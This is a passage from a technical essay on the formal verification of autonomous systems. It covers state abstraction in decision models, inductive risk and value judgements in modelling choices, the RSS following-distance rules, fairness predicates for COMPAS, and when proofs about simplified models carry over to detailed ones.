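0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

and the robot passes. If they remain separate, the wheelchair state has a risk of 10% and the robot fails. The arithmetic is correct in both models. A wheelchair user who has ten such encounters, each independent of the others, has about a 65% chance of at least one near miss, but the merged model contains no state from which anyone could work that out.

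The 95% is also a choice. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) defines a merged state's rewards and transitions as weighted averages over the detailed states inside it. The definition requires only that the weights add up to 1. The paper's experiments weight every detailed state equally. With equal weights, the merged pedestrian state has a risk of 5.5% and fails. If the weights come from observed traffic, the verdict depends on where that traffic was observed. The robot passes as long as wheelchair users make up no more than one in nine encounters, so it might fail outside a hospital with the same sensors and software.

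### How small an error reverses an obligation

A nearly correct average can still produce the wrong "ought". In a figure that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use to explain their logic, an agent can take one of two actions. The first is a coin toss that yields 10 or 5, for an average of 7.5, and a fact B is true either way. The second leads to another choice, between a certain 7 and a gamble worth 6.8 on average. If the agent takes the certain 7, a fact A is true and B is false. The second action is therefore worth 7, so the coin toss is optimal and the agent ought to see to it that B.

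Suppose the model overvalues the coin toss by 0.26 and undervalues the other action by 0.26. The correct values are then 7.24 and 7.26, and the agent has no obligation to bring about B. It ought to bring about A if obligations depend on whole policies, but neither A nor B if they depend only on the first action, because the gamble, in which B is true, remains open after that action. A single wrong probability could have a similar effect. The model gives the better result of the coin toss a 50% chance, but if the true chance is below 40%, the toss is worth less than the 7.0 the model assigns to the other action.

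An agent that followed the mistaken model would lose only 0.02 in expected value, which would be negligible for most engineering purposes. But the obligation depends on which action ranks first, and when two actions are close, a tiny change in value can swap their places. A cautious checker could treat every action within some margin of the best as possibly optimal, and report an obligation only if all of them guarantee the result. With a margin of more than 0.5, it would report no obligation to bring about B.

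### What the error bounds cover

Researchers have studied for decades how much an agent loses when it plans with merged states. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, organised the field around five rules, which Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, later summarised. The rules permit someone to merge states that agree on:

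1. their rewards and their chances of leading to each merged state;
2. the value of every action under every policy;
3. the value of every action when the agent behaves optimally afterwards;
4. the best action and its value;
5. the best action alone.

Under any of the first four rules, the best policy for the merged model is also best in the detailed one. Under the last rule, it may not be. For example, suppose a junction has two roads, one to a hospital and one to a dead end, and the best action on either road is to keep driving. The last rule allows the roads to be merged because they share the same best action. In the merged model, neither turn at the junction is better than the other, although only one leads to the hospital.

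Exact agreement is rare, so Abel and colleagues allow small differences. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that for every action the optimal Q-values of any two merged states differ by at most ε. An agent that follows the merged model's best policy then loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy in the detailed model. With γ = 0.95, as in their experiments, this is 800ε. No policy can be worth more than 20 at that discount, so the bound is meaningless once ε reaches 0.025. If the modeller instead merges states whose rewards and transitions are within ε of each other, the bound also grows with the number of detailed states. For a model with 50,000 states, as many as the cart-pole model has, ε would have to be below about 26 billionths for the bound to have any force.

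These are worst cases, and results are often better in practice. In a simulated taxi task, Abel and colleagues could merge some states with no loss of value up to an ε of about 0.025. Above that, the value fell sharply because merging had removed information the taxi needed to complete its job.

The same analysis helps somewhat with fragile obligations. Abel and colleagues prove that each Q-value in the merged model is within ε / (1 − γ) of the correct one, or 20ε at the discount above. Opposite errors in the Q-values of two actions could therefore close a gap of 40ε between them. To rely on a gap of 0.5, on a scale where the largest reward is 1, a modeller would need ε below 0.0125.

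But the bounds limit lost value, while the second step of the check concerns the probability of a labelled event. The smaller the penalty for a harm, the easier it is to merge people at higher risk of it with others. If a near miss reduces value by 0.1, the difference between a 1% risk and a 10% risk changes the expected value by only 0.009. A modeller who sets ε at 0.01 may then merge the wheelchair users with everyone else, if nothing else separates them.

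A harm that the rewards ignore can disappear from the model altogether. Abel and colleagues test a grid of ten rows and four columns where the only reward is at the top, so moving up is always best. Every square in a row has the same value, and the exact version of the rule reduces the 40 states to ten without any loss. Suppose that one column ran over a playground and the rewards ignored it, as the drone's rewards do. Each merged state would then contain one playground square and three ordinary ones, and the model could not represent a route around the playground. A modeller can prevent this by merging only states with the same labels. That protects only the distinctions somebody has already labelled, so the pedestrians in the robot example would still merge if the only label were "pedestrian".

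## In what sense are modelling choices value judgements?

A modeller who puts wheelchair users and other pedestrians into one state may just want a smaller model and have no opinion about wheelchair users. Philosophers of science have argued since the late 1940s about whether technical decisions like this one involve ethics. Their main argument concerns inductive risk, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a scientific claim.

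### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting a probability

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the fact that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Scientists make the same decision when they follow a statistical convention. A scientist who tests at the 5 per cent level accepts a one in twenty chance of reporting an effect when there is none.

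Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. Whether it should accept that the whole batch is safe depends on whether the batch is for children or for pet monkeys, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. No single decision can suit both the physician and the vet. If the laboratory gives them both the probability that the batch is safe, each can weigh it against how bad a mistake would be in their own case.

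Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to state that the probability is p, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that it is p, so the problem returns. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that kind either, but listed the objection among difficulties that "may be fatal" to the view. A footnote discusses a possible answer from Rudolf Carnap's theory of confirmation. In that theory, the probability that evidence gives to a hypothesis is a matter of logic, so there seems to be nothing to accept. But many functions could assign these probabilities, someone has to choose one, and Carnap called that choice a practical decision.

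People who verify AI systems can make a version of Jeffrey's reply. They can say that they report only the theorem "in M, P holds", which is true whatever anyone values, and never accept that the drone is safe. That is correct, but they have no theorem to report until someone has chosen M, just as Carnap's theory gives no probability until someone has chosen the function. The drone passes in a model with a 10% chance of a gust and fails in a model with a 15% chance. Both results are theorems, and anyone deciding whether to let the drone fly needs to know which model to rely on.

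Jeffrey's advice still helps, but only with choices that appear in the model as numbers. A verifier can leave such a number open and report the verdict for every value it might take. For the drone, the specification holds whenever the chance of a gust is at most about 13.4%, so a park manager with local wind records can work out the verdict without relying on the modeller's estimate. But if the states do not record whether a pedestrian uses a wheelchair, readers cannot restore that distinction by adjusting a parameter.

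### Errors that the final figure conceals

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends Rudner's argument to decisions that scientists make long before they have a result. The main example is a 1978 study in which Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years. Regulators relied heavily on it. Pathologists have examined the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times and reported a different number of tumours each time. For the third reading, in 1990, a contractor assembled seven pathologists at the paper industry's request. They could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they took majority votes.

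A pathologist who counts every borderline rat liver as harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, which puts the public at risk. Counting them all as cancerous will tend to make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and industry may pay for unnecessary regulation. Hiding which dose each rat had received could have reduced the problem, but the livers from the two highest doses showed obvious poisoning, so the pathologists could recognise them.

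Scientists then had to decide whether there is a dose below which dioxin causes no cancer. The study had only about 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect one extra cancer per hundred rats. Countries that assumed a safe dose set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

This weakens Jeffrey's reply, because a physician or regulator who receives only the final probability cannot correct for how someone read the slides. Labels such as "near miss" create the same problem in a verified model.

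Douglas argues that values help researchers decide which error to risk when the evidence leaves room for error. She does not treat values as evidence, so wanting a claim to be true is still no reason to believe it. Values also have no role in choosing which error to risk when the chance of error is negligible or when a mistake would affect nobody outside the research. Her example of the second case is work on the coherence of atom beams.

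The argument still has opponents, including Brian MacGillivray, who rejects it for risk assessment. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) grant that his criticisms defeat some versions of the argument, but maintain that enquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. The balance between missed dangers and false alarms seems to be one of these. A program can calculate how often each will occur at every threshold, but someone still has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed danger.

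### Models with a purpose

Engineers usually build a model for a purpose, which may give them a reason to prefer a less accurate model. Some elderly people wear a device that calls for help if they fall. It treats a fall as a sequence of weightlessness, impact, stillness and a change in the body's position, with a threshold for each stage. Thresholds that are too high make the device miss real falls, while thresholds that are too low cause false alarms, which annoy the wearer, who may stop using the device. The engineer has to set the thresholds with the wearer's welfare in mind, and the setting that classifies the most movements correctly may not be the best one.

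A more accurate model can also be worse for its purpose. Software that maps drainage across a landscape often treats a single low cell surrounded by higher ones as a measurement error. This assumption is usually right, so it makes the map more accurate overall, but it erases small wetlands, which absorb floodwater and shelter rare species. A conservation planner therefore has good reason to prefer the noisier map. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, suggest judging models by their adequacy for a purpose, which allows ethical and practical aims to count openly. By that standard, a model could be adequate for proving that a drone reaches the hospital but not that it treats the people below it fairly.

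When the purpose is social, designers can leave out most of what matters. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe five "abstraction traps":

- Framing: the designer models the algorithm without the people and institutions that act on its output.
- Portability: someone reuses a system in a social setting for which it was not designed.
- Formalism: the designer treats a formula as the whole meaning of a contested idea such as fairness.
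- Ripple effect: the designer overlooks how people and institutions will change once the system is in use.
- Solutionism: the designer never considers that the best answer may involve no technology.

Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, write that most formal definitions of fairness represent only the people a system makes decisions about, an omission that fits the framing trap. A model of parole decisions, for example, will rarely include the prisoners' dependants.

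### A test for value-laden choices

It is useful to call a modelling choice a value judgement only when a defensible alternative would change the verdict or shift risk from some people to others. Whoever makes such a choice is helping to decide who would be harmed by an error, even if they think of the choice as purely technical.

Merging wheelchair users with other pedestrians passes this test, because the delivery robot meets its 2% limit in the merged model but not when the two groups are separate. Rounding often fails the test. In the earlier example, where a coin toss is worth 7.5 and another action is worth 7, the coin toss ranks first whether a program rounds values to one decimal place or to five, so the agent's obligations are the same and nobody's risk changes. But if the actions were worth 7.24 and 7.22, rounding to one decimal place would produce a tie, and an obligation might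 disappear. Whether a choice passes the test therefore depends on the model, so a modeller cannot draw up a permanent list of harmless choices.

The part of the test about shifting risk is needed because some modelling choices change who faces a risk without changing the verdict. Suppose the robot can take either of two routes, and both keep the risk of a near miss below 2%. A small change in the rewards may send it past a nursing home instead of an office block, and the specification would still hold.

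The word "defensible" excludes alternatives that the evidence rules out. The chance of a gust, for example, is a matter of fact. If good records show that it is 10%, a modeller who uses 10% is not making a value judgement, even though the verdict depends on the figure. If the records are compatible with anything from 10% to 15%, the modeller has to decide whether to risk setting the figure too high or too low, and Rudner's argument applies. People will sometimes disagree about what counts as defensible, and the test covers only the alternatives that somebody thinks of trying.

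### How far behind should a car stay?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules for self-driving cars, developed by the company Mobileye. It suits the test well because its designers published their reasons. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Nothing can guarantee that a car will never be hit, so RSS is meant to guarantee that the car never causes an accident. Its designers wanted an interpretation of the duty that agrees with human judgement, allows practical driving and is efficient to verify.

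The first rule is not to hit someone from behind. To make this precise, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car keeps accelerating during its response time and then brakes until it stops. The smallest safe distance between the cars is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car, u is the speed of the front car and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a and then brakes by at least b, while the front car brakes by at most B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the braking distance of the front car.

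Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and a maximum braking of 8 m/s². The safe distance then depends on the other two numbers as follows:

| Response time | Rear car brakes by at least 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes by at least 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 111 m | 66 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 83 m | 42 m |

A car following 60 metres behind another is too close in three of these four cases and must brake once its response time is over. In the fourth case it has no duty to brake. The derivation of the formula is equally valid in all four.

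These numbers meet the test for value-laden choices because they affect who bears which burdens. If every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum distance, a lane would carry about 930 cars an hour with gaps of 111 metres and about 2,300 with gaps of 42 metres. Long gaps delay travellers, while short gaps endanger the people in both cars if the rear car cannot brake at 6 m/s², for example on a wet road.

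The assumption about the front car involves a similar trade-off. If that car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the 42-metre gap should be 53 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum. But a designer who assumes unlimited braking must treat every car ahead as stationary, which would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They conclude that regulators should set reasonable values.

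*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. Like any proof, it depends on assumptions, and it does not determine how cautious the ones about braking and response times should be.

### Accidents between other people

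RSS considers cars in pairs. A car works out how each nearby car limits its acceleration, then obeys the strictest limit. Mobileye chose this approach largely because it makes computation and proof easier. Suppose RSS also required a front car to speed up a little when another car approached fast from behind. The front car might then have to accelerate because of the car behind and brake because of the car ahead. To resolve such conflicts, the program would have to consider all the cars together, which takes more computing and a different kind of proof. The designers therefore chose definitions that avoid these conflicts. The need for an efficient proof thus helped to determine that, under the basic rule, a driver has no duty to speed up to help the driver behind.

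Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that a car can contribute to an accident without being in it. If it brakes repeatedly, the driver behind may have to do the same, and a third car may hit the second. RSS does not make a car responsible for accidents between two others. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take this to mean that RSS permits a car to refrain from refraining from causing one. In their logic, this is equivalent to deliberately seeing to it that the accident happens, which requires an action that guarantees the accident. They conclude that RSS in effect allows cars to facilitate accidents between others.

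The formula covers fewer cases than this conclusion suggests. Repeated braking seldom guarantees a collision, because the other drivers could have left more room. Mobileye can also reply that the pairwise limits prevent all collisions if every car follows the rules. RSS has a further rule that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left this rule out of their analysis as too vague to formalise, but Mobileye's definition of it concerns collisions involving the car itself. If other drivers follow too closely, a car could still brake for no reason and obey the rules on distance from other cars, while the people further back bear the risk.

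Translating the rules into logic requires more choices. One RSS rule is that "right-of-way is given, not taken". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas found that an obvious formula for this rule absurdly implied that a car sliding uncontrollably into a junction ought to see to it that everyone else gives way. They replaced it with a formula under which a car that has not been given the right of way must not proceed.

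Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also give two versions of the rule against hitting someone from behind. If a collision becomes unavoidable, the obligation disappears in the first version, while the car trivially satisfies it in the second. Neither version counts the collision as a violation, so a designer who wants to record a violation would need to check whether the car broke an earlier obligation. In their first analysis of RSS, all the drivers share one goal and agree on the value of each possible future, which is convenient but rules out conflicts of interest between them.

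### What counts as fairness in COMPAS?

COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya and Rao (2025) used an automated theorem prover to check COMPAS and a system for predicting loan approvals against their formulas for ethical properties. Both systems failed some important fairness and non-discrimination properties and satisfied others. The method also produces counterexamples, which can show a designer how a system breaks a rule. To interpret a pass, a reader needs to know which predicate (a function that returns "true" or "false" for whatever it describes) stands for fairness.

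One of Priya and Rao's sample properties is "forbidden to consider sensitive features in predictions". They give the example that a system should not base decisions explicitly on gender. A system that never receives a defendant's race would satisfy a similar rule about race, even if it relied on postcodes closely associated with race. A system that used race to correct a known bias against one group would violate the rule.

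Other predicates compare results between groups. Nashed and colleagues note that some definitions of fairness require a score to mean the same thing for every group, while others require the groups to experience comparable errors. A system can satisfy one and fail the other. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in group A reoffend, compared with 20 out of 100 in group B, and that a system produces these results:

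| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of those, people who reoffend | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Of those, people wrongly labelled high risk | 10 (20%) | 4 (5%) |

The label is equally reliable in both groups and identifies 80% of the reoffenders in each. A theorem prover could therefore confirm that the system is fair in the first sense. But a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get the wrong label in group A as in group B. Better engineering can reduce the errors but cannot remove this conflict entirely. If the groups reoffend at different rates, any fallible label that is equally reliable in both and identifies the same share of reoffenders must wrongly label different shares of the people who will not reoffend.

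The word "reoffend" also needs a rule for when it applies. Court records can show a new arrest or conviction, but not every new offence. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, people who behave the same way may receive different labels in the data.

Priya and Rao prefer general properties of a system to rules about individual actions, partly because they worry that detailed rules multiply and reflect personal biases. General properties reduce the number of rules, but each one has more influence on the verdict. Priya and Rao acknowledge in a footnote that formalisation may leave out human judgement and the complexity of particular situations, and they intend it to support ethical reasoning, not replace it. The theorem prover cannot determine which of the two kinds of fairness in the table to use, and the people affected may want different ones. A judge who relies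 on the label has reason to want it to be equally reliable for both groups, while a defendant in group A who will not reoffend has reason to want equal rates of wrongful labelling.

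## When does a proof about an abstraction hold for the system it simplifies?

Even after a designer has settled every choice in a detailed model, including those about values, the model may have too many states to check. The usual remedy is to prove the property in a simpler model and infer that it holds in the detailed one. Whether that inference is valid is a mathematical question about the two models, separate from whether the detailed model matches the physical machine.

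For a machine that controls a physical process, the detailed model is often a hybrid automaton. It has a finite set of modes, such as "cruising" and "braking", and some real-valued variables, such as position and speed. Each mode has differential equations, which determine how the variables change over time, and an invariant, which gives the values at which the automaton may stay in that mode. Each transition between modes has a guard, which gives the values at which the automaton may switch, and a jump rule, which resets variables at the switch.

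*Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Krishna and Trivedi, 2015) uses a bouncing ball as an example. The model has one mode, in which the ball moves freely under gravity. When the ball reaches the ground, a transition reverses its velocity and multiplies it by a number c to account for lost energy. If c is below 1, each bounce is shorter than the last, and the ball makes infinitely many of them in a finite time. For a ball dropped from 10 metres with c = 0.5, that time is about 4.3 seconds. The model has no moments after that, which is the only reason it satisfies the claim that nothing bad happens after the fifth second.

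No program can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether a given property holds. Krishna and Trivedi prove this by showing that a hybrid automaton can simulate a simple computer, storing a counter's value n as 1/2ⁿ in one of its variables. A program that could check every hybrid automaton could therefore decide whether any computer program ever halts, which is impossible. A program can always check a finite model, given enough time and memory, so engineers look for a finite model they can check in place of the detailed one.

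### Matching every step

A simple model simulates a detailed one if it can match every step the detailed one takes. Each detailed state must be represented by an abstract state with the same labels. Whenever the detailed model can step from s to t, the simple model must be able to step from the state that represents s to the state that represents t. If every detailed starting state is also represented by an abstract starting state, the abstraction is conservative, because every detailed path has a counterpart in the simple model.

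Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, proved that if a property holds on every path of such a simple model, it holds on every path of the detailed one. A property that fails in the simple model may still hold in the detailed one. They applied the method to an arithmetic circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

A failure found in the simple model may be a false alarm, because the model can join steps that never follow one another in the real system. Suppose the model records only whether a delivery robot is far from a pedestrian, near or touching. A robot that approaches from far away has time to slow down and always stops. A robot that comes round a corner and is already near may not stop. The model therefore has a step from "far" to "near" and a step from "near" to "touching". Together they form a path from "far" to "touching" that is spurious, because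 the real robot never follows it. For the same reason, proving that something is possible in the simple model does not prove that it is possible in the real system, since the only path that makes it true may be spurious.

Bisimulation adds the reverse condition, that every abstract step must have a matching step from every detailed state that the abstract state represents. The robot model fails this condition because a robot that has slowed down cannot take the step from "near" to "touching". Bisimilar models satisfy the same formulas of the usual temporal logics, including those about what is possible.

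An abstraction of a program can be exact in this way if the merged values behave alike under every operation the program performs. Keeping only the last digit of each whole number is exact for a program that only adds and multiplies, because the last digit of a sum or product depends only on the last digits of the numbers in it. It is not exact if the program also compares two numbers to find the larger. *Discrete abstractions of hybrid systems* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, 2000) shows that certain classes of hybrid systems also have exact abstractions, because they can be reduced to purely discrete systems that preserve every property definable in temporal logic.

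Bisimulation can also distinguish models that produce the same histories. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, note that this happens only when a model leaves some outcomes open. For example, one car commits to a lane before a junction, and another decides at the junction. Both may have the same possible trips, but only the second still has a choice on arrival. A list of possible trips is enough to check safety, but an obligation depends on what the car can still choose.

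### Matching within a tolerance

Exact matching is often too strict for physical systems, because the observed values in the two models must be identical at every step. Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, allow an error of ε. Under their definition, a relation between the states of two models is an ε-approximate bisimulation if, for every related pair of states:

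- the outputs, such as the two positions, are at most ε apart;
- every step that either model can take from its state has a matching step in the other, and the two steps lead to another related pair.

The error therefore never exceeds ε, however many steps the models take. To show that a vehicle stays 5 metres from an obstacle, an engineer can prove that the simple model stays 5 + ε metres away.

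Pola and colleagues prove that such a model exists for any ε above zero if the system is incrementally stable, meaning that two copies of the system that start in different states and receive the same inputs converge. If the state space is bounded, the simple model is also finite. A car is not incrementally stable, because two cars that start ten metres apart, facing the same way, stay ten metres apart if they receive the same steering and throttle commands. *Approximately symbolic models for a class of continuous-time nonlinear systems* (2019) calls the condition restrictive and covers some systems that lack it, but uses simulation, which is weaker than bisimulation. With simulation, the original system may have a controller even if none works in the simple model, a limitation Pola and colleagues point out in an earlier one-sided method.

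Disturbances such as wind require a further condition. Ordinary matching allows a step in the simple model to correspond to a step in the detailed one that happens only if the wind blows a certain way, so a strategy that works in the simple model may fail in the detailed one. *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2007) addresses this with "alternating" approximate bisimulation, which treats the controller's choices and the disturbances separately. A strategy then carries over whatever the disturbances are.

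### A vehicle in 1,000 cells

For a vehicle, then, engineers often settle for a conservative abstraction. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe how to build one in four steps. Inexperienced modellers tend to make a particular error at each step:

1. Divide the state space into cells. The error is to leave some detailed states without a cell.
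2. Add transitions between cells. The error is to omit a transition that the detailed system can make.
3. Remove spurious behaviour. The error is to remove it without a certificate that this is safe.
4. Translate the specification into a statement about cells. The error is to choose a translation that can hold in the simple model when the original specification fails in the detailed one.

Their running example is a vehicle in an area 50 units by 40. Its state is two position coordinates and a heading. A fixed controller steers it, and it moves 2.5 units per time step. It must come within 8 units of (40, 20), and until then it must stay inside the area and more than 5 units from an obstacle at (25, 25).

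Ten intervals in each dimension give 1,000 cells, each measuring 5 units by 4 units by π/5 radians (36 degrees) of heading. The tutorial swaps the breakpoints for the two position dimensions. Copying them would produce a grid that stops at 40 in the direction where the vehicle can reach 50, leaving part of the goal zone without cells, which is the error described under the first step.

The zone within 5 units of the obstacle overlaps six of the 100 position cells and touches a seventh at a single point, but no cell lies wholly inside it. If a modeller marked a cell as unsafe only when all of it was in the zone, no cell would be unsafe and the model would leave out the obstacle. Marking a cell as unsafe only when its centre is in the zone is also unsound. The cell from 20 to 25 by 28 to 32 would be marked safe because its centre is 5.6 units from the obstacle, but a vehicle in that cell at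 (24, 29) is only 4.1 units away.

Peper and colleagues therefore translate "more than 5 units away" as "every point in the cell is more than 5 units away". All seven position cells then count as unsafe at every heading, so 70 of the 1,000 cells are unsafe, and the unsafe area grows from 79 square units to 140. Likewise, a cell counts as part of the goal only if all of it is within 8 units of (40, 20). Only four position cells qualify, so the goal shrinks from 201 square units to 80. A vehicle that meets the stricter requirement also meets the original one.

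The detailed model also simplifies, because it checks the vehicle's distance from the obstacle only once per step. The vehicle can be just over 5 units away at two successive checks and pass within 4.85 units in between, which refining the cells cannot reveal.

### Where the vehicle can go next

To add transitions conservatively, a program must find everywhere the points in a cell can go in one step. The simplest method encloses that region in a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, and adds a transition to every cell the box touches. For example, one cell covers positions from 10 to 15 in the first direction and from 8 to 12 in the second, with headings from 0 to 36 degrees. One step takes the vehicle to between 12.0 and 17.5 in the first direction and between 8 and 13.5 in the second. The box touches four position cells, including the one where the vehicle started.

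If the true region is curved or slanted, the box also covers places the vehicle cannot reach, which creates spurious transitions. A polytope, a shape with flat sides at any angle, can fit more closely but takes longer to compute. Building the vehicle's model with 216,000 cells took Peper and colleagues 9 seconds using boxes and 162 seconds using polytopes.

A third method chooses random states, runs each for one step and records which cells it started and finished in. This creates no spurious transitions, but it can miss real ones. Peper and colleagues therefore add a statistical certificate. If c₁ is the number of transitions seen exactly once in N samples, then with confidence 1 − δ the total probability of all unseen transitions is at most

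c₁/N + (2√2 + √3) √(ln(3/δ)/N)

With 10,000 samples, 12 transitions seen once and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.0935. The tutorial concludes, with 95% confidence, that the model contains every transition whose probability is at least 10%. That is true but uninformative here, because each cell is 0.1% of the space and no single transition can have a probability above 0.1%.

The bound on the total is also weak. A random state has a 7% chance of moving into one of the 70 unsafe cells, so the certificate alone cannot rule out that the model lacks every transition into them. In practice, about 700 of the 10,000 samples would end in those cells, so the model would not realistically miss all of these transitions. But it could realistically miss a rare transition into the obstacle, and the certificate gives little protection against that.

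### Removing behaviour that cannot happen

Some of the vehicle's cells have a transition back to themselves, because a vehicle that starts near one side of the cell is still inside it after one step. The model therefore contains a path on which the vehicle stays in the cell forever, which would make it impossible to prove from the model that the vehicle reaches its goal.

A modeller can remove such a loop after proving that the vehicle has to leave. In the cell described above, a vehicle must keep its heading between 0 and 36 degrees to remain, so it moves at least 2.02 units in the first direction at each step. The cell is 5 units wide, so the vehicle leaves within three steps. However, the vehicle can stay for a second step, and removing the loop excludes that possibility. The resulting abstraction is sound for claims such as "the vehicle eventually reaches the goal", but a false claim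 that it arrives within a certain number of steps could be verified.

Peper and colleagues also offer a statistical version. If 100 random trajectories all leave a cell within ten steps, their formula gives 90% confidence that at least 97.7% of trajectories do. (They print 79%, which is the figure for ten trajectories.) This is good evidence, but after removing a loop on this basis, the model no longer supports a strict proof.

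Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement finds and removes other spurious paths. When the specification fails, the model checker returns a path of cells that violates it. A program then follows this path in the detailed model. It starts with all the points in the first cell, calculates where they can go, keeps those that land in the next cell on the path, and repeats. If no points are left at some stage, the path is spurious. The program then splits a cell at that stage to separate the points that can continue from those that cannot, and runs the model checker again. If some points reach a real violation, the detailed model has a fault.

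### How much the method can prove

Peper and colleagues tried the workflow on the vehicle and two other systems. One was an artificial linear system that spirals towards a fixed point. The other was the mountain car, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, here controlled by a trained neural network. The table gives the share of truly safe cells that the model checker could verify, before and after removing certified loops. They used a much finer grid to determine which cells were truly safe.

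| System | Boxes | Polytopes | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, 10,000 cells | 93.1% → 93.1% | 94.1% → 94.1% | 94.2% → 94.2% |
| Mountain car, 10,000 cells | 83.6% → 89.5% | 89.1% → 89.8% | 90.0% → 93.3% |
| Vehicle, 216,000 cells | 19.2% → 19.6% | 19.5% → 40.1% | 24.0% → 63.0% |

For the vehicle, a separate comparison at the same grid size gives starting figures of 21.7%, 22.0% and 27.1%, and the tutorial does not explain the difference. Either way, about four out of five safe cells failed to verify with boxes, so a failed check is only weak evidence that the vehicle is dangerous.

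Sampling has the best score for every system and the weakest guarantee. The score counts safe cells that the checker verified, but not unsafe cells that passed because a transition was missing, so it cannot show whether getting the extra successes reduced soundness.

Refinement had mixed results. For the mountain car, refining a coarse grid of 400 cells with boxes raised the score from 8.1% to 43.0%, but took 77 minutes and produced about 6,500 cells. A plain grid of 10,000 cells reached 83.6% in a fifth of a second. For the vehicle, refinement with boxes lowered the score from 9.4% to 4.5%. Peper and colleagues attribute this to the vehicle's many loops, which refinement has trouble removing.

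### Which obligations carry over?

These results concern what a system does. None of the works above extends them to what an agent ought to do, so the following deduction is new and rests only on the definitions. It applies to the interval test in the model checker that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote, which discards an action only if its best value is below the worst value of some other action. The deduction needs three assumptions:

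- The agent has the same actions in each detailed state as in the abstract state that represents it, and every detailed history that follows an action has a counterpart that follows the same action.
- For each action, the range of values in the simple model contains the true range.
- A is a property that has to hold on every path, and the modeller has translated its labels conservatively.

Suppose the test discards action K in the simple model because action L is better. Then

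true worst of L ≥ abstract worst of L > abstract best of K ≥ true best of K

so L dominates K in the detailed model too. An action that is optimal in the detailed model can therefore never be discarded in the simple one. If the checker proves that every action left in the simple model guarantees A, then every truly optimal action is among them and guarantees A on all its abstract paths. Each of its detailed paths has an abstract counterpart, so it guarantees A there as well. The agent ought to see to it that A in the detailed model.

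The simple model may omit obligations that the car actually has. Suppose braking is worth between 6 and 8 and always avoids a collision, while not braking is worth between 2 and 5 and may cause one. Braking is always worth more, so the car ought to avoid the collision. If the simple model widens the ranges to 5.5–8.5 and 1–6, they overlap, so both actions count as optimal and the obligation disappears.

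A permission that holds in a simplified model may not hold in the detailed one. In the widened model, the formula for "the car is permitted to see to it that it collides" is true, because an action that counts as optimal leaves a collision open. The same formula is false in the detailed model. A spurious history can also make a permission wrongly true, even if the ranges are exact. A refusal of permission does carry over, because it is an obligation to the contrary. A designer can therefore rely on a simplified model more for prohibitions than for permissions.

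Claims about what an agent does deliberately are also unreliable in a simplified model. An agent deliberately ensures A only if A was not already certain, so one spurious history without A can make an inevitable event look like a deliberate act. The opposite mistake, missing a deliberate act, is more dangerous. A car meets the obligation not to deliberately ensure a collision if it leaves some chance of escape, but that escape may exist only in the simplified model. The checker could then prove that the car ought to refrain from ensuring a collision, although one of the car's optimal actions in the detailed model makes the collision certain.

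### When the assumptions fail

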